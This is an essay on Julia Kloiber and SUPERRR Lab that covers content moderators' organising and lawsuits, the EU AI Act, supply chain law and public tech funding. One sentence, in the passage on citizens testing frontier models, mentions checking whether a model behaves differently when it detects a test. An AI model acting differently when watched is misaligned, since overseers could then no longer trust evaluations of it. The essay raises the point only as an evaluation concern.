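After the Berlin meeting, the moderators wrote a manifesto with eight demands, which Foxglove's *Social media content moderators in Germany launch manifesto for change* (2023) prints in full. They wanted pay that reflects their skill, a hazard bonus of at least 35% of salary, and independent mental health care at any hour. They also demanded support for unions, equal treatment for moderators in every country, and an end to restrictive non-disclosure agreements, outsourcing and oppressive surveillance. More than 300 moderators signed, around 6% of the estimated 5,000 in Germany. About three quarters of the signatories (231) withheld their names. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany social media moderators form first industry wide collective in Europe* notes that TikTok and Meta did not answer the *Financial Times*'s questions about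 the demands.

On 6 June Kloiber and Motaung gave their re:publica keynote, "Exploitation as a Service", in which they promised to go beyond working conditions and discuss visions for the field. Eight days later Kloiber put three recommendations to the Bundestag's digital committee. The government should commission an empirical study of content moderation and press the EU to improve working conditions through the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The committee should also work with the Bundestag's labour committee. She suggested that the European Commission write guidelines on training and reasonable targets, and that moderators get health protection modelled on that of police officers and soldiers.

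In her first proposal, she concedes that testimony alone was not enough. Her third proved sensible within the hour, when a member for the far-right AfD asked why the digital committee was discussing the subject. Members of several other parties thanked the moderators and promised to pursue it, but the committee's only formal action was to take note.

Soon after Haksöz testified, Telus put him on paid leave and began an internal investigation. According to Reuters' *Content moderator in Germany put on leave after testifying over work conditions* (2023), the company said that he "did not honour" his employment agreements and that his allegations did not reflect its business or the health support it offered. Ver.di called the suspension union-busting, because he was helping to run the election of a works council, the body that represents German employees to management. Fourteen members of the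 Bundestag signed a petition in his support. Telus then tried to dismiss him, but he won in the labour court at first instance.

The election went ahead. Foxglove's *German content moderators strike a blow against Facebook’s union-busting* reports that candidates on ver.di's list won 14 of the 18 seats. Haksöz was among them, which gave him strong legal protection against dismissal. The vote is useful evidence because it was open to everyone on the Essen staff and doesn't depend on who chose to attend a meeting in Berlin. It doesn't prove each allegation about the workplace, but it makes it hard to dismiss the complaints as those of a few activists.

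### The Kenyan lawsuits

Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019 while he was trying to form a union. In 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Emotional labour offsetting* discusses his suit alongside that of Selena Scola, a moderator in California who sued Facebook in 2018 over psychological harm. Facebook settled Scola's case for $52 million. Motaung faced an additional obstacle because Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that had not employed him.

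The moderators whom Sama dismissed in 2023 brought a second case. In June that year a Nairobi court made an interim finding that Meta was their main employer, because they did its work, under its rules and on its systems. Motaung told the Bundestag that this was a heavy blow to outsourcing. Court-ordered settlement talks then failed. According to Kloiber, neither Meta nor Sama accepted the demands for union rights, proper psychological care and damages. Her article, published some months after the finding, says that the legal action had so far been unsuccessful. Her description and Motaung's are both defensible, because the moderators had won on a principle but had not got their jobs back or received any compensation. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's objections, which allowed the cases to go to trial.

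In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports a further suit, for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (about $28 million), against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that another Kenyan ruling gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the places where they work. If courts apply that ruling to moderators, outsourcing will protect platforms less. The main dispute, over who is accountable for the damage to moderators' mental health, was still open in November 2026, when Ngugi raised it in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

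The Kenyan government is reluctant to drive employers away. Kloiber noticed in 2023 that it warmly welcomed the new jobs, and Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Gathimba's article concerns a different lawsuit, over posts that preceded the murder of an Ethiopian professor in 2021, but the government has the same interest in outsourcing in both cases. Platforms can also move the work elsewhere. Kloiber could not find out who had taken over Meta's African moderation after 2023. In April 2025 *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced it to Accra in Ghana, where about 150 people worked for Majorel and moderators again complained of trauma and low pay. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, rejected the allegations.

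Moderators have organised across borders too. McIntyre (2025), in *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings*, reported that moderators in Turkey were suing Telus, which had dismissed them after they tried to unionise. Unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi in April 2025. SUPERRR has stayed involved and widened its work to include people who prepare data for AI. In *Unfiltered*, at re:publica in 2024, Kloiber and Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who represents the Kenyan moderators, spoke of "Big Tech and Big AI" together.

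### Whether AI is replacing moderators

In 2023 a member of the committee asked whether AI could spare people from seeing the worst material. Kloiber called the idea of AI fully taking over the job something of a pipe dream. She said AI was very poor at judging video, where it "de facto" did not work at all, and neglected languages other than English. She also thought a full takeover undesirable, because the systems are opaque and because political comment and satire need judgement. She added that companies like to talk about AI because then they don't have to talk about working conditions.

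Her claim about video did not hold up for long. By 2025 the video platform TikTok said that automated systems found and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. That summer it planned to close its moderation department in Berlin, which had about 150 employees, saying that it wanted to streamline its operations. ver.di said that AI and outside contractors would take over the work, and the moderators went on strike in July. TikTok employed them directly and they had a works council, conditions that Kloiber had held up as the better model two years earlier.

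Other job losses that look similar have different causes. Telus dismissed about 2,000 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended a moderation contract there, and Meta said it had moved the work elsewhere. In April 2026 Sama announced it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep Meta's work. Sama had left content moderation three years earlier, so these were probably data jobs. The cuts show how much such jobs depend on a single customer, but they aren't evidence that AI replaced anyone.

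Where AI takes over only part of the work, the rest could become harder. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn explain in *Inside content moderation* that algorithms sort the material first and pass unclear or sensitive cases to people, so moderators often get the most complex and distressing ones. They draw on earlier research but also cite Kloiber, with whom Mosene has worked, so their support isn't wholly independent. Unclear cases also aren't necessarily gruesome. Software can recognise a known video of a beheading more easily than it can interpret a joke, and if platforms used it for such videos and left the jokes to people, moderators would see less violence and more satire. The effect on moderators depends on which cases a company leaves to people and how many people it keeps. The 2023 manifesto contains no demand about either.

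## Her alternatives: public participation, law and public funding

In her 2024 article on moderators, Kloiber called for stronger regulation of technology companies. By the time of her 2026 essay for Publix, she had lost much of her faith in regulation. She complains that negotiators spend years on European rules, then weaken them and finally give them up in response to threats from the United States. She now expects change to start in neighbourhoods and libraries.

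### Principles, cards and imagined futures

SUPERRR's own participatory work began with specialists. According to SUPERRR Lab, four of its team members, including Kloiber, developed the Feminist Tech Principles with 21 outside contributors, using money from the Robert Bosch Foundation. The contributors included Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, and Sarah Chander, who campaigned on the EU AI Act for the network European Digital Rights. SUPERRR calls the principles "only a snapshot" by people with particular experiences and privileges, and invites criticism.

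SUPERRR's *The Feminist Tech Principles, Iteration 1* sets out twelve principles, which range from the planet to the individual. It calls for marginalised groups to take part at every stage of design and policy, and for public funders to value maintenance at least as much as innovation. It also demands "red lines" for technologies that are too harmful to use, and processes for "feedback, evaluation and veto". The veto is the boldest demand, because it would stop officials from consulting people and then ignoring them. It is also the least worked out. One group of patients might want to block diagnostic software that another group wants, and somebody would have to decide between them.

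SUPERRR turned the principles into a deck of cards to prompt discussion. According to Science Gallery London's *Feminist Tech Card Deck*, each card carries a quotation and questions linked to the principles. Players draw a card and share their answers, or use the deck alone. They can add their own principles and questions on blank cards.

Kloiber and her colleague Quincey Stumptner used the deck in a workshop at an autumn school called AI Anarchies. HOLO's *Feminist Tech Futures* documents the whole workshop. The participants split into four groups, drew a card and discussed its question in relation to a principle of their choice. Each person then wrote down one value for the future, and the participants interviewed one another about these values while making friendship bracelets. Finally, each group picked a value and a principle and built a scenario around them.

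One group imagined the Papaya Republic, set in Colombia in the year 3000. The country has given up economic growth, and people get only as many papayas as the land can sustainably supply. Citizens may take one long-distance flight every five years, so a "papaya pilgrimage" has become a ritual, and Europe is making reparations.

The exercise took people from a general value to actual limits on what anyone may have, and most discussions of values don't get that far. But HOLO's summary of the Papaya Republic includes no AI or other digital technology and doesn't explain who enforces the flight limit. Stumptner later wrote twenty questions for testing such scenarios. One of them, quoted in HOLO's *SUPERRR Lab Share Probing Questions That Stress Test Future Scenarios* (2024), is how a scenario dismantles or reproduces colonial continuities. The Papaya Republic would do poorly on this question,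 because in it Colombia still grows tropical fruit for visitors who fly in.

HOLO also concludes that whoever asks a question sets the context in which others think about it, which applies to the deck too. Kloiber objects when technology companies do this. The blank cards help a little, but players reach them after SUPERRR has set the theme.

The "What if?" toolkit grew out of a 2024 pilot that SUPERRR ran with Futures Probes and twelve partner organisations, including Wikimedia, the AIDS charity Deutsche Aidshilfe and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. SUPERRR's *What If?* describes the toolkit as a loose collection of analytical methods, drawing and body-based exercises, prompts for reflection and a recorded meditation. Groups use them to question the future they take for granted, imagine one they would prefer and turn it into a strategy. Since the toolkit launched in early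 2025, SUPERRR has used it in workshops with researchers, artists and grassroots groups, according to its *Building Political Imagination*. SUPERRR credits the toolkit to several of Kloiber's colleagues, but not to her.

### The library sessions

In 2026 SUPERRR held a series of sessions in Berlin libraries that were open to anyone. The resulting booklet, SUPERRR's *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths* (2026), reports 14 sessions. Kloiber says more than 500 people attended, from school pupils to pensioners. People had warned her that the subject would be too complex for anyone outside technology policy.

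About 50 people came to the Pankow session on 28 January, according to Distillations/Constellations. Two speakers gave three-minute talks in German on what AI can't know about people, avoiding the usual borrowed English terms. Kloiber then led the discussion. After about an hour, an older man said these sounded like problems of society rather than technology, and asked how technology could solve them. Some visitors had come to all three January sessions and wondered aloud where they would see each other the following week.

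SUPERRR's *AI*, a review of the series by one of the speakers, reports that visitors were more critical of AI than the public's reputation suggests. The speaker concedes that the visitors were self-selected, since few people go out on a freezing evening to hear about AI myths unless they are keen. A series title that promises myths and misconceptions will also attract people who already have doubts, so the sessions can't show how many Berliners share those doubts.

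A lottery would reduce that bias. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 people chosen largely at random, who recommended in 2017 that the country relax its abortion law. A parliamentary committee considered their recommendation, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Unlike SUPERRR's sessions, the assembly also had a parliament that had asked for its advice and had to respond.

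SUPERRR Lab has looked for partners in government. In 2022 it called the principles and cards a first step towards a policy that officials could use. It told Winchell (2023), in *Rebooting*, that it had begun working with the federal Justice Ministry in autumn 2021 on the design of digital public spaces. Neither text mentions a resulting law or official decision. The library sessions' most tangible result so far is the booklet.

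Free time alone doesn't equip citizens to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Finding out whether such a model could help someone build a weapon, or behaves differently when it detects a test, takes specialists with access to it. But juries routinely reach verdicts using forensic evidence they could not have produced, and citizens could likewise decide how much risk to accept, who pays for the tests and what happens when a model fails. This would require specialists who don't depend on the companies and months for a citizens' assembly to do its work, by which time the model it discussed may have a successor.

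### What she has said about regulation

The EU AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Kloiber doesn't name it in her Publix essay or her article on moderators, and none of the posts that SUPERRR Lab listed between December 2025 and March 2026 is about it. These sources don't support crediting her with a detailed position on the Act. Most relevantly, she complains in her 2024 article that digital policy concentrates on platforms, the use of AI and the protection of users, and often forgets working conditions. She thinks this neglect also fails users, because badly treated moderators do worse work.

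The Act largely supports her view. It treats the labelling of training data only as a matter of data quality and sets no standards for the pay or health of the people who do it. It does more for workers whom AI systems manage, since employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, for example to monitor performance. In *Die KI-Verordnung und ihre Folgen für die Arbeitswelt*, written for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, Fülöp (2024) asked what further measures would make the law serve employees and called for them to have a stronger say. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, notes that the Act does not regulate AI exhaustively, so national governments have room to act.

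AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* (2025) calls the law an important step for fundamental rights "with major flaws" and notes that it is built as product safety regulation. That design determines what affected people can do. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, and people can demand an explanation when a high-risk system helped make a serious decision about them. Public bodies must assess the effects of many such systems on fundamental rights before using them. Civil society has seats on a forum that advises the Commission, but nobody gets the veto that SUPERRR wants. The Act also bans social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, though many groups campaigned for such bans and SUPERRR can't claim them as its own.

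Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers employers' duty to inform staff and the assessments of fundamental rights, which are among the parts that matter most to affected people.

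Kloiber's description of the rules as watered down therefore fits the timetable well, but it fits the enforcement powers over general-purpose models less well, because those powers took effect on schedule despite American complaints about European digital law.

Companies also have a strong position in drafting the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the European committee drafting the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also discusses who is represented in this work. Kloiber's claim that industry sets the terms is close to literally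 true here. Talks in libraries will not change this unless someone follows up in the committees, which takes staff and money. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) addresses its proposals for enforcing the Act to funders as well as campaigners.

### Her part in Germany's digital strategy

As a member of the advisory board, Kloiber co-wrote its closing report of December 2024 with the other members, DigitalService and civil servants. The report describes the German government's digital strategy as "no real strategy", only a collection of more than 140 measures that ministries had submitted one by one. The board recommended bringing in outsiders while the government is drafting a strategy, when they can still prevent mistakes. This recommendation is close to SUPERRR's principles, but the report doesn't show which recommendations were Kloiber's.

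The board's work shows that participation inside government can limit what the public learns. When the BMDV appointed the board in 2022, with a professor and a representative of the Federation of German Industries as chairs, the ministry promised to publish regular updates on the projects after the meetings. For the 2024 programme, the participants agreed not to report on individual projects and to keep speakers' names confidential. Officials probably admit problems more readily under such rules, and the board could still publish a harsh verdict on the strategy as a whole. But the public can't tell which projects changed because an outsider objected.

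### Whether the Supply Chain Act covers digital services

At the end of her 2024 article, Kloiber said she would spend the next few months looking into how far the German Supply Chain Act applies to digital services such as content moderation. The Act's definition of a supply chain includes every step, in Germany or abroad, that a company needs to provide its goods or services. A social network can't run without moderation, so moderation is part of its supply chain.

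The difficulty is that the Act applies only to firms that have their headquarters or a registered branch in Germany and employ at least 1,000 people there. Meta runs its European services from Ireland and probably falls below that threshold. An outsourcing firm with enough staff in Germany would have duties towards its own moderators. A German carmaker that buys labelled street scenes from a supplier in Nairobi would have to check for risks there, such as unsafe work or the suppression of unions. If the supplier subcontracted the labelling, the carmaker would have to investigate the subcontractor only once it had concrete signs of abuse.

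Enforcement is weak and may get weaker. The Act created no new right to damages, although unions and non-profits can sue in Germany on behalf of victims who have a claim under other law. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to replace the Act, and that September its cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations.

A European directive on the same subject could eventually apply to the platforms themselves. The EU cut it back sharply in early 2026, but it still covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover in the EU, wherever their staff work. Meta earns many times that. Companies must comply from July 2029. The answer to Kloiber's question is therefore yes for digital services in general, but German law gives the moderators she met in Nairobi little leverage over Meta.

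### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord tests Kloiber's claim that industry sets the agenda. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

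Much of this fits her account. The companies could have declined, and they will hire their own auditors. The steps Reuters reported concern what happens inside the firms, and give no say to data workers or people who live beside a data centre. The name also suits the industry, because it gives ordinary software such as spam filters the same label as the industry's most ambitious promise. "Super Intelligence" usually means a future system far beyond human ability, but the administration uses it for all AI, and an executive order told federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

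But the government chose that label and announced the deadlines, and companies seldom seek the burden of outside audits. The accord looks more like a bargain between two powerful parties than an agenda one of them dictated. It fits Kloiber's complaint that ordinary people have no part in such decisions better than it fits the claim that companies make them alone.

### Public money

The Prototype Fund, which Kloiber co-founded, takes a more practical approach by paying people to build alternatives. The federal research ministry provides the money and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany runs the programme. Individuals and small teams living in Germany apply with ideas for software that serves the public, such as tools for data security or civic participation. A jury of experts helps choose the projects. For years the winners received coaching and up to €47,500 each for six months of work,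 and the limit rose in later rounds. In return, they must publish their code under an open licence.

The grants are tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Funding two dozen projects at €47,500 each costs about €1.1 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, or more than €1.1 million every ten minutes on average. A grant of this size will not produce a rival to a frontier model.

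Public funding can be useful without matching the industry's spending on data centres, because a small open-source tool can serve thousands of organisations. Public money can also support larger projects. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose code and training data are open to inspection. It was well behind the best commercial models, which limits its use as a replacement, but a public authority that needs a model it can examine may accept that.

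Short grants also have a weakness that Kloiber's advisory board identified in government projects, where temporary funding often produces finished software that nobody can afford to run. The same can happen to a prototype after six months. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which Krakenbürger of Code for Germany co-founded in 2022, addresses this by paying for the upkeep of open software that others already depend on. In 2023 it gave €1 million to GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers. Such funding is close to what SUPERRR calls for in its principle on maintenance.

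### Refusing generative AI

SUPERRR has chosen not to use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in its own work. HOLO's *Feminism Will Not Be Automated* (5 September 2025) reported the decision and quoted Lindinger's reasons. Lindinger sees feminism as a duty to work on the world and on oneself, and thinks that handing this work to AI means shirking responsibility. She also thinks the Feminist Tech Principles are incompatible with systems that exploit people and resources and carry on historical injustices. "Opting out is the first step of resistance," she writes. Kloiber runs SUPERRR, but the argument is Lindinger's.

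The boundary between purpose-built and generative AI is hard to draw. In the review of the library series on SUPERRR's website, the speaker lists quick translation, accessibility and some programming among the valid uses of purpose-built AI. Many translation and coding tools now rely on the same kind of model as chatbots, so a ban on generative AI can rule out uses that a colleague finds helpful.

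Refusal may also reduce SUPERRR's influence. Officials who use these systems every day may not listen to advisers who don't, and people who avoid a fast-changing technology can easily misjudge it, as SUPERRR did when it wrote that AI can only reproduce the past. But people don't expect campaigners to use what they campaign against, such as tobacco. An organisation that speaks for exploited data workers is also more credible if it doesn't buy what they helped to make, and a non-profit that manages without chatbots shows that adopting them is a choice.

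The comparison with tobacco suits the moral argument better than the question of expertise, because researchers can study smoking without smoking, but the best way to find a model's errors is often to use it. SUPERRR could do that without letting a chatbot write its texts, by testing the systems that a job centre or a school plans to buy and taking the results to the next library session.
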